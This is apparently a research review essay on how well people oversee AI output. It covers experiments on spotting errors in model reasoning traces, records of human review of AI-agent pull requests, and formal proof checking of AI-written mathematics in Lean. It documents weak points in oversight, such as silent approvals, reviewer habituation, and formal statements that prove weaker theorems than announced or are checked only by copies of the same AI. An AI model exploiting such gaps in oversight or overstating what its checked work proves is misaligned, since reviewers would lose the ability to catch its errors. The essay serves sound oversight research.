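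We therefore can't tell from the acceptance rates how many people noticed the errors. Trust in the information did fall, from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale, so at least some participants noticed. Many also said they had used the explanations to check the model's logic, but these accounts may be no more reliable than mathematicians' accounts of skimming. Participants also judged whether each explanation was correct, which would be a more direct measure, but the study does not report a detection rate.

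### Changing how the reasoning looks

If people miss errors because the reasoning is tiring to read, a better layout might help. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) with 125 undergraduates, using arithmetic problems written for schoolchildren. Each student reviewed ten solutions of four to seven steps in one of four formats. They marked each solution correct or incorrect and, if incorrect, gave the number of the faulty step.

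One group read ordinary text. The other three used interactive displays, with the problem and a summary on one side and the solution on the other. Matching colors helped students follow a quantity from step to step. One display kept the text but divided it into short pieces, another showed the solution as lines of simple code, and the third showed it as a graph of quantities connected by operations.

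| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty steps located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Zhou and colleagues call the first column an error-detection rate, but it covers all ten solutions, only nine of which contained an error. A student who marked every solution incorrect without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average in any of the four groups. Finding the faulty step by luck is harder, so the second column is better evidence that students were following the solutions.

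The graph group detected more of the errors than the text group, regardless of how students judged the sound solution. The text group detected 71% of the errors if all its students judged that solution correctly, and 82% if none did. The same calculation gives between 84% and 95% for the graph group. We can't work out whether the displays made students more suspicious of sound solutions, because each student saw only one.

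It isn't clear that the graph itself caused the improvements. All three interactive displays beat ordinary text, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. They shared the side-by-side layout, the summary and the colors, any of which could have helped. Zhou and colleagues also report exactly the same overall test statistic for accuracy, localisation and time, which is very unlikely for three different measures. The statistics for the separate comparisons with ordinary text do differ between measures, and they support the improvements in accuracy and localisation but not the saving in time.

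### When people prefer a less helpful format

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six formats for presenting a model's reasoning. They recruited 50 people through university classes. For the error-finding part, each person saw one problem solved in all six formats, some with a planted error, and had to choose the faulty step or say there was none. The problems came from collections of school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles.

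People noticed that something was wrong in 92% to 96% of the faulty solutions, whatever the format. The formats differed more in whether people then chose the right step and whether they complained about sound solutions:

| Format | Right step chosen, of faulty solutions where people chose a step | False alarms on sound solutions | Chosen as most helpful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 people |
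| A series of smaller questions | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Several attempts and the most common answer | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Direct answer, with no request for reasoning | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| A plan followed by a solution | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
| A general template applied to the problem | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

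People seem to be poor judges of what helps them check reasoning. The most popular format was a plan followed by a solution, but in the faulty solutions where people chose a step, they located the error only 57% of the time with this format, compared with 95.5% with plain text. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning had gone wrong, the largest group chose the series of smaller questions, which had the highest false-alarm rate.

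The false-alarm rates rest on very few answers, however. The difference between plain text and a plan is two mistaken complaints against five, which could easily be chance. The localisation gap is larger and less easily explained by chance, but the errors came from only nine problems, and an error in a plan may have been harder to locate than the corresponding error in plain text. Some of the factual errors appeared only in the smaller-question and template formats.

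The task was also easier than an audit would be. The solutions averaged about four steps, so someone guessing at random would choose the right step about a quarter of the time. Everyone saw the same problem six times, so they could compare a faulty solution with a sound one. The formats appeared in random order, so this repetition did not consistently favor one of them, but it probably raised all the detection rates.

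Zhou and colleagues kept the content of each solution and improved the display, and ordinary text came last. Lim and colleagues compared different ways of writing the solution, several of which added plans, extra questions or templates, and ordinary text came first. Both results make sense if people check better when each step is easy to find and there is little else to read.

Sun and colleagues showed participants the explanation immediately, after a short delay, or only when they pressed a button, and found that the display method had no significant effect on trust or acceptance. With about 23 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect.

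### Using the reasoning to solve a problem

Outside experiments, people usually read an AI model's reasoning because they want an answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with 559 Americans, who each solved ten logic problems with help from an AI model. The problems were like those in the LSAT, the American law school admissions test. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw a short summary of the reasoning, and the third saw the full reasoning before deciding whether to press a button for the answer.

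The researchers chose problems on which the AI models were right exactly half the time. A participant who copied every answer would score 5 out of 10, and to do better they had to recognize some of the wrong answers.

| What participants saw | Actual score | Score they thought they had | Trust (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 |
| Answer and summary | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 |
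| Full reasoning, then answer on request | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 |

The summaries increased trust but not scores. This is bad because participants trusted the AI model more without getting any better at telling when it was wrong. Both groups used GPT-5, so the comparison is fair.

Seeing the full reasoning appears to have made participants do worse. Those who saw it scored only 0.46 points more than they would have by copying the model, compared with 1.18 points for those who saw only the answers. But GPT-5's full reasoning is not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, for this group. They chose problems on which the two models scored the same, so a difference in the models' accuracy does not explain the result. The models may still have differed in how clearly they wrote, how persuasive their mistakes were, or how well they answered participants' follow-up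 questions.

The button is another complication. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped by giving people a chance to think before seeing the answer. But it could have hurt if some participants guessed the model's answer from its reasoning and guessed wrong. To isolate the effect of length, an experimenter would have to show some people one model's full reasoning and others a summary of it, with the answer presented in the same way. Until someone does that, it is safe to conclude only that people did worse with this model's long reasoning, and its length may not be the cause.

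All three groups overestimated their scores by about two points. Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to which ones were right. When one right and one wrong answer from the same participant are picked at random, the participant was more confident in the right one only 56% to 59% of the time, where chance is 50%. This is a problem for any plan that relies on people to check more carefully when they feel unsure.

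### Which steps people read in a long trace

The solutions in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and Lim and colleagues had at most a handful of steps, but current AI models can write a hundred or more, so most readers will have to choose what to check. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to diagnose the errors in an example and describe their approach. Some started by checking whether the model's plan was reasonable. Others went to the main assumptions and results, or looked for places where the model repeated itself, which they took as a sign of difficulty. Several complained that the reasoning was too long and that they couldn't trace a conclusion back to its premises, especially where the model had gone back and corrected itself.

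Nine people are too few to show how common each strategy is, but their answers show that different reviewers may spot-check different parts of the same trace. Lim and colleagues found something similar even in short solutions. When they asked people to pick the most important step, agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 across the six formats, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Several people reviewing the same trace might therefore cover more of it together, but a single reviewer who checks only the "key" steps may miss one that another reviewer would consider essential.

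Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a tool that marks suspicious steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them. They watched 16 people use it on two problems, one of which had a 97-step trace. A mathematics undergraduate found an error in that trace without reading every step. She started from the final answer and followed the red links back to a subtraction, where the model had written that it needed to borrow from the thousands column but had not reduced the digit there.

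The other problem was about baseball statistics. The participant working on it noticed that the model had introduced a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established, without finding any new evidence. A reviewer who spot-checked only the later steps would see the figure stated confidently and miss the warning much earlier in the trace.

On 13 long traces that people had labeled sentence by sentence, the tool marked 80% of the faulty steps, but only 31% of the steps it marked were faulty. Users therefore have to check each warning themselves, and if they check only the marked steps, they will miss the other fifth of the errors. The 16 participants rated the tool's help in locating errors 6.25 out of 7. But Chen and colleagues did not measure how many errors people found with or without the tool, and Lim and colleagues' participants had also liked formats that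 did not help them much.

### Good conditions for finding errors

These experiments measured detection rates mostly in people who knew they were looking for errors and who read short pieces of reasoning that often contained one. About three-quarters of Park and colleagues' cases had a planted fault, as did nine in ten of Zhou and colleagues' and somewhat under half of Lim and colleagues'. An overseer of a reliable AI system would encounter errors much less often.

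This matters even if people check as well at work as they did in the experiment. In Park and colleagues' study, about 92% of error reports concerned reasoning that was faulty. Suppose a reviewer with the same detection and false-alarm rates reads 1,000 traces, of which 50 are faulty. The reviewer would report errors in 29 of the faulty traces and in 147 of the 950 sound ones, so only about one report in six would be justified. Real reviewers would probably become more reluctant to report errors, as people tend to when errors are rare, and would then miss more of the faulty traces.

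The length of a reasoning trace could be just as damaging. Lim and colleagues' participants raised false alarms on 7.7% of the sound plain-text solutions, which had about four steps each. At the same rate per step, a reader checking a sound 97-step trace would have about an 86% chance of raising at least one false alarm. Few readers would keep checking for that long, but those who stopped early would leave some steps unchecked.

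The participants were mostly students and crowd workers, and specialists reading about their own subject would probably recognize more bad steps. But the students who checked school arithmetic already knew the subject well, and they still failed to locate about a third of the errors with ordinary text.

Fernandes and colleagues' study provides the best evidence of what people do by habit, because nobody told the participants to look for errors. When participants later described how they had used the AI model, only 21% of those who saw the full reasoning and 29% of those who saw summaries described working out their own answer and comparing it with the model's. In the full-reasoning group, 35% mainly took their answers from the model, and one of them wrote that they "just followed exactly what it suggested". These are self-reports, and someone can check a step without first solving the problem.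 Even so, many participants did not describe checking the reasoning, though they had it in front of them and knew they were taking a test.

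## Records of code review since AI agents began writing code

People in the experiments above knew they were being studied. Sites such as GitHub, where programmers share code, record what reviewers do in their ordinary work, so this data can be better evidence of their habits. Many of the pull requests in recent records come from AI agents, which write code and submit it for review with varying amounts of human direction.

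The log of a pull request usually lists the comments, approvals and requests for changes, with the time of each and the account responsible. As with referees' reports, a comment on a particular line is good evidence that someone read that line, while an approval without a comment shows very little. Some checking leaves no trace, because a maintainer, someone who looks after a project, can read a change carefully and merge it without commenting. Reviewers also sometimes express a judgment by making a small correction themselves, and *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) points out that formal review labels miss this.

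Like other records of ordinary review, logs can't give a detection rate. They show how much visible reviewing people do, and what kind.

### Review before AI agents

Code review was often light before AI agents began writing code. In 2013, Rigby and Bird found that reviews typically involved few people, a brief discussion and a quick approval. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) summarizes two large studies from 2014. Gousios and colleagues found that projects decided most pull requests within a day. Tsay and colleagues examined 659,501 pull requests and found that an author's history with a project and social ties to its maintainers raised the chance of acceptance more than including tests did. Maintainers, like the mathematicians who trusted published proofs, seem to have relied partly on knowing the author.

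*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the median pull request in early 2025 changed 35 lines, and 31% changed ten lines or fewer. People reviewed about 89% of the company's pull requests but commented on only about 39%, so they approved roughly half without comment. Few of the pull requests carried an AI label at that point.

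### Comparing changes within the same projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in fairly popular GitHub projects and found no recorded review for 61.4%. Of the 12,975 with a review, AI reviewers alone handled 58.8%, people and AI reviewers together handled 31.1%, and people alone handled 10.1%. Overall, 15.9% of the agent-written pull requests had a recorded human reviewer.

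Some projects record few reviews of anyone's work, so the lower overall review rate for agent-written pull requests doesn't necessarily mean that people let agents' work through unread. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects with both agent-written and human-written pull requests, the difference disappeared. A human reviewer took part in 2,896 of 9,616 agent-written pull requests (30.1%) and 1,718 of 5,574 human-written ones (30.8%). Subtracting these projects from the totals leaves a rate of only about 10% for agent-written pull requests in the remaining projects. Those projects lower the overall rate, but the data contain no human-written pull requests from them for comparison.

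The mix of reviewers did differ within the shared projects:

| Recorded reviewers | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| People and AI | 24.4% | 14.3% |
| People only | 5.7% | 16.5% |

On agent-written pull requests, 25.9% of human comments were commands to an AI agent, such as an instruction to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Excluding these commands and others addressed to automatic tools, pull requests with a human reviewer averaged 1.4 human comments when an agent wrote them and 2.4 when a person did.

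This is weak evidence that people check agents' code less carefully. Someone who finds a bug in an agent's code has good reason to tell the agent to fix it, so a command may follow a careful reading. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me), which are not evidence of checking. Duma and colleagues also did not control for the size or difficulty of the changes.

### When the reviewer is the person who ran the agent

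In *On Autopilot?*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) started from the same collection of agent-written pull requests and examined merged pull requests that people had opened after working with an AI agent. In 79.0% of these, nobody except the creator and automated accounts had left a comment or review, compared with 19.8% of merged pull requests by people without a recorded agent, from the same projects and period.

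However, only 1.7% of the pull requests that agents opened under their own accounts had no human feedback. It is unlikely that reviewers looked at nearly all of these and only a fifth of the others. Much of the gap probably comes from how Gao and colleagues counted feedback. They counted comments from the person who asked for the work as outside review if the agent opened the pull request, but not if that person opened it under their own name. The two groups may also differ in tools and tasks.

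Even for human-written work, the studies report different review rates. Gao and colleagues found feedback from another person on about 80% of merged pull requests, while Duma and colleagues found a human reviewer on 31%. One likely reason for the gap is that Duma and colleagues counted any pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had approved it.

Newcomers, who have written none of a project's code before, usually get more feedback than its main contributors. Gao and colleagues found that newcomers with AI help got less. Of their merged pull requests, 86.8% had no outside feedback, compared with 60.6% for the contributors who had written the most code. This finding is harder to explain by how feedback was counted. Newcomers' AI-assisted work also merged after an average of about four hours, compared with 3.7 days for newcomers working without AI. The researchers suggest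 that the newcomers using AI may have chosen easy tasks. The study also did not link different usernames belonging to the same person, so some of these newcomers may have contributed before under another name.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, show how much depends on whether the person who ran the agent counts as a reviewer. They calculated these shares of merged pull requests within each project and then averaged across projects:

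| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone independent reviewed 48.0% of the human-written pull requests. For the agent-written ones, the share was 25.4% if the person who ran the agent counts as the author, and 65.5% if the agent does.

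The person who ran the agent is partly a reviewer and partly an author when it comes to catching bad steps. They did not write the code, so they can read it with fresh eyes, but they set the task, may share the agent's misunderstanding of it, and probably want it finished. A second person is more likely to question whether the task made sense.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of all merged agent-written pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, slightly below the steady rate of about 14% for human-written ones. In projects that sometimes skipped review, the share of agents' work that went unreviewed was 69% for tests, 41% for reorganizing existing code and 25% for bug fixes, while the rates for human work hardly varied by type of change. Maintainers may be reserving their attention for changes that seem risky. If so, skipping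 review of tests is questionable, because a bad test can make faulty code look correct.

### A company that doubled its output

The public records contain little information about how busy the reviewers were. A study by He and colleagues used more complete data from their company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 at the start of 2025, and about 90% of pull requests had an AI label.

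The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The company made up the difference largely with automatic reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |

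The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell by 21 percentage points, and 18 of those points were reviews with comments. Silent approvals stayed near half of all pull requests. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but roughly doubled their silent approvals.

Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for careful reading and to have approved the remaining pull requests without it. But automatic reviewers might have caught the obvious problems first, leaving people less to comment on, or the code might have improved. The waiting times favor the first explanation. Among pull requests with a human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first code to merging before the surge, and at least 73 hours in 2026. Overall waiting times fell only because fewer pull requests received human comments.

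Reviewers did not pay less attention to code because it was AI-written. He et al. compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-labelled ones were just as likely to get a human review, received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to a decision. The company applied the labels itself, so they may also mark more complicated work. Still, we would expect these results if reviewers were more careful with each AI-written change but had too many to read.

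### Reverted changes and missed errors

If reviewers were letting more errors through, developers might revert, or undo, more changes after merging them. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly. The researchers take this, along with similar evidence on later fixes, as a sign that quality did not suddenly drop, but they warn that these measures miss defects.

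Reverts are a poor measure of missed errors. Developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, trace it to that change and decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. The password-logging flaw in Braz and colleagues' experiment, for example, would have left the program working, so its developers might never have had a reason to revert the change. Like conclusion checks, reverts mostly reflect mistakes that produce a visibly wrong result. If people read less of the code, they may also notice fewer problems after merging it.

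He and colleagues estimate that at the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as without AI but 1.8 times as many pull requests, so reverts fell as a share of pull requests. They also estimate that developers produced 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Without the company's issue tracker, the researchers can't tell whether those fixes repaired old defects or new ones from AI-written code.

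The researchers also tried a more direct test, measuring how often a developer opened a bug fix in the same part of the company's code within a week of merging their pull request. This was 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-labelled pull requests, but new features were also 4.8 points more common, so the developers seem to have simply been busier. The test can't link a fix to the change that caused the bug. It also misses fixes by other people and bugs that surface after more than two weeks, the longest period the researchers tried.

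Merging is an even weaker sign of quality, because the decision to merge is part of the review. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) found that faster merging and higher acceptance rates for agents' bug fixes were not consistently associated with better code afterwards.

### Review in open-source AI projects

The people building AI systems are a particularly important group of reviewers. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, which proposes testing whether developers understand their own projects, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analyzed 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organizations that do AI work. They compared early 2024, before AI agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if someone other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

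About 80% of merged pull requests with no detected AI use had a human review throughout. The rate for those with detected AI use was lower, with a median monthly gap of 8.1 percentage points. However, the gap vanished when the researchers weighted repositories by their number of regular contributors instead of counting every pull request equally:

| Share with a human review | Early 2024 | June 2026 | June 2026, weighted by contributors |
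|---|---|---|---|
| No AI use detected | 77% | 78.8% | 78.2% |
| AI use detected | – | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| Very high-volume accounts | 49% | 19.8% | 43.9% |

Repositories with many AI-written pull requests, few contributors and little review could produce this pattern. Duma and colleagues similarly found that much of the apparent difference came from differences between projects. Both sets of figures are valid. The unweighted ones show what share of the merged work a person reviewed, while the weighted ones are closer to what a typical contributor would see. The comparison is also imprecise because Bodkin and colleagues could detect AI use only when a tool left a trace, so some of the "no AI" group must be AI-written too.

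The last row covers 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. Bodkin and colleagues call them "fleet operators", which suggests people running many agents, but they defined the group by volume alone and did not check whether the accounts used AI. About half of the accounts' work already went without human review in early 2024. Part of the later fall in the human review rate came from repositories joining the sample, since the rate in June 2026 was 43.6% among repositories active throughout.

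From April to June 2026, these accounts produced 15% of all merged pull requests but 38% of those merged without a human review. They are the main reason the share of all merged pull requests with a human review fell from 76% in early 2024 to 69%, while the rate for ordinary pull requests without detected AI use hardly changed.

Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell from 3.96 in early 2024 to 1.82 for pull requests without detected AI use and 1.44 for those with it. They suggest that reviewers are paying less attention, but in their data much of the fall came from larger changes. For pull requests without detected AI use, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per reviewed pull request fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. Those with detected AI use averaged 770 lines and received about the same number of comments,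 1.11. Some of the extra lines may be in generated files, which the count includes but nobody needs to read. But if reviewers make about one comment however long the change is, they are probably leaving more of each long change unchecked.

### Why reviewers' statements and the records differ

Most practitioners in the survey by Rahman and colleagues said they required more evidence before approving AI-written changes. Some review records are consistent with this. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyzed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code. That result covers only changes that people discussed, so it excludes any that nobody reviewed.

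The survey responses and the review logs could both be right, as the company in He and colleagues' study shows. Reviewers can give each AI-written change a little more attention than a comparable human-written one while the share of changes that get any careful attention falls. The survey was about the standard people apply, whereas the logs mostly show how much work they had time to review to that standard.

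Many unreviewed changes may also never have reached a reviewer like those in the survey. When someone runs an agent and merges the result alone, no colleague can ask for more evidence. Some of the evidence that reviewers want is also not logged. Rahman and colleagues' respondents gave higher priority to running AI-written code on their own computers, and a reviewer who does this and finds no problem may approve the change without mentioning the test.

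Reviewers may also begin with a strict standard and relax it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. Between their earliest and latest reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that a reviewer's experience still predicted approval after controlling for calendar date, which counts against the explanation that agents simply improved over time.

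Agarwal and colleagues found that fewer agent-written changes now go unreviewed, but reviewers can still have become more willing to approve the changes they see. That willingness doesn't prove carelessness, because these reviewers may have learned which tasks their agents do well and stopped assigning the others. To distinguish deserved trust from habit, researchers would need to know how many errors were in the changes these reviewers approved.

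## Long proofs, undetected errors and checking by machine

Records of code review show how much people review, but not which errors they miss. In a few cases from mathematics, however, we know which step was wrong, who had read it and how long it took anyone to notice.

### Errors that stood for years

Part of the work that won Vladimir Voevodsky the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, relied on a paper he wrote in 1992–93. Voevodsky (2014) recalls in *The Origins and Motivations of Univalent Foundations* that several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own research, but none noticed a mistake in the proof of a key lemma. He found it only in 1999–2000, when he lectured on the material and Pierre Deligne, another Fields medalist, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky couldn't save the lemma, but he proved a weaker one that was enough for all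 the applications, and published the corrected arguments in 2006.

The experience scared him. He concluded that when a trusted author's technical argument is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct, it is "hardly ever checked in detail". Mathematicians' survey answers about trusting authors are consistent with his point about trust. Resemblance to known arguments is a separate problem, because a reader who recognizes a familiar type of argument may think they have checked it.

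Another of Voevodsky's errors lasted longer. In 1998, Carlos Simpson published an argument that the main theorem of an earlier paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true, but Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the fall of 2013. Simpson had checked the conclusion and found a counterexample, but he could not say which step of the proof was wrong, so other mathematicians could not easily tell whose mistake it was. Voevodsky and Kapranov both had strong reputations by 1998. According to Voevodsky, other researchers stopped using the theorem, but nobody challenged the two men on it.

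Some errors are found sooner. Voevodsky also describes a mistake that Andrei Suslin found in a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch soon after it was published. The correction replaced one paragraph with thirty pages.

These cases show that specialists can study a proof, build on it and still miss a bad step. We can't use them to estimate how often this happens, since Voevodsky chose them because they alarmed him, and they can't include errors that nobody has found yet.

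### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual pyramid of oranges at a grocer's, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson completed a proof in 1998 and submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*. The proof consisted of about 300 pages of text and three major pieces of computer code.

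The journal appointed a panel of twelve referees, who ran a seminar on the proof and worked on it for about four years. Their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. Robert MacPherson, the editor, told Hales that the referees had "run out of energy". He explained that they were 99% certain because they had checked many individual claims, some of which took weeks, and every one had turned out to be right.

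That is a very thorough spot check, but it is better at showing that errors are uncommon than that there are none. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and referees check 200 of them at random. If ten steps are wrong, the referees have about an 11% chance of missing them all. If only one is wrong, they have an 80% chance of missing it, and a single error can invalidate a proof. The panel presumably chose the claims that looked most doubtful, which should have improved its chances of finding any errors.

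The full proof appeared in 2006. By then Hales had started a project to put it in a form that a computer could check completely. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) lists errors in the original. According to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, the project succeeded in 2014, after about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts. So the referees were right to be confident in the theorem, even though some details of the published proof were wrong. The formal proof followed a reorganized argument, so it does not confirm every step that the referees read.

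### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. A person or an AI model writes definitions, a statement and a proof. Most of the software helps to construct the proof, for example by filling in routine algebra. Errors in that part do little harm, because a much smaller program called the kernel then checks every proof.

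The kernel has a fixed list of rules for deriving one statement from others. One rule, for instance, lets it derive *B* from *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". If a step doesn't match a rule, the kernel rejects the proof. In HOL Light, the proof assistant that Hales and his colleagues used for most of the Kepler proof, the kernel is only a few hundred lines of code. People can examine those lines carefully once and then rely on them for every proof.

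Machine checking removes several of the weaknesses of human reviewers. The kernel applies the same rules from the first line to the last, regardless of who wrote the proof or how believable its conclusion is. It also rejects any step that lacks a justification, an omission that the readers of AI-written moral reasoning mostly missed.

A kernel can contain a bug. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, mentions a recent one in Lean, the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. The usual protection is to run the same proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. A false proof would then pass only if every kernel had a flaw that let it through.

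### What people still have to check

A proof can pass the kernel and still depend on something nobody has proved. Lean allows an author to write "sorry" in place of a missing proof, or to declare a new axiom, a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. An author could declare the Kepler conjecture as an axiom and then prove it in one line by citing that axiom. This is easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list shows any use of "sorry". Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms.

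Checking that the formal statement means what the author says it means is harder. Take the twin prime conjecture, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. In other words, however large a number *n* we choose, some prime *p* is larger than *n* and *p* + 2 is also prime. Here are two attempts to write this in Lean:

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
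∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". The first line is the conjecture. The second differs by one symbol and is trivially true. It requires only a number *p* such that if *p* is larger than *n*, then *p* and *p* + 2 are prime. We can always choose *p* = 0, because zero is never larger than *n* and an if-then statement counts as true when its condition is false. The proof takes one line and uses no facts about primes. Lean would rightly accept it, so someone who reported only that "the proof is checked in Lean" would be telling the truth, even though the proof does not establish the conjecture.

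Buzzard gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. His faulty version is false because it doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake is less dangerous than the one in the twin prime statement, because nobody can prove a false statement, and failed attempts would eventually lead someone to recheck the wording, which would not happen with the twin prime statement.

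The formal statement of a theorem can be short enough to check by hand. The main theorem in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015) is that, for any packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* of at least 1, the number of ball centers within distance *r* of the origin is at most π*r*³/√18 + *cr*². A ball of radius *r* has *r*³ times the volume of a ball of radius 1, so dividing by *r*³ gives the share of space filled, which is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, ignoring balls that stick out at the edge. As *r* grows, *c*/*r* approaches zero, which leaves π/√18, or about 74%. Someone who follows this and checks the definition of a packing knows what the proof's 500,000 lines prove without reading them.

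Other statements depend on far more definitions. Buzzard reports that one formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, Lean's expert-checked library of mathematics. The startup Axiom has formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. But about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the final statement means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups.

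He considers the proof the strongest evidence that Axiom's statement is right. This is reasonable for a theorem that gives a complete list, since a wrong definition of one group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem impossible to prove. But a proof would not reveal an error that made the theorem easier to prove, like the one in the twin prime example.

### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

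On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models, about 45% of them with Lean code. It soon withdrew three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard later found that for about 38 of 290 papers, the code did not state the main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw Lean code attached to a paper could easily have assumed that it did.

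OpenAI's next result was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on October 18, and OpenAI had a Lean version the next day. It published both on October 26, after asking outside experts how to release them. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes the experts' role as organizing groups to understand the results. A machine had checked every step before most specialists could have read any of the proof. People still had to check the statement and work out why the proof succeeds.

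A result announced the same day shows why the formal statement needs its own check. OpenAI and Anthropic both disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers need to solve certain logic puzzles. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced. Anthropic's paper says that AI models wrote its Lean proof and also compared it with the printed version. Lean's check of the steps doesn't depend on who wrote them. But a model that misunderstands a definition while writing the formal statement may repeat the mistake when comparing the two versions, so the comparison most needs an independent reader.

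Humans did a much better job of checking Anthropic's counterexample to the invariant subspace problem, partly because it is only five pages long. A Hilbert space is a space where lengths and angles make sense, and an operator is a linear rule for moving its points. The question was whether every bounded operator on a standard infinite-dimensional Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation.

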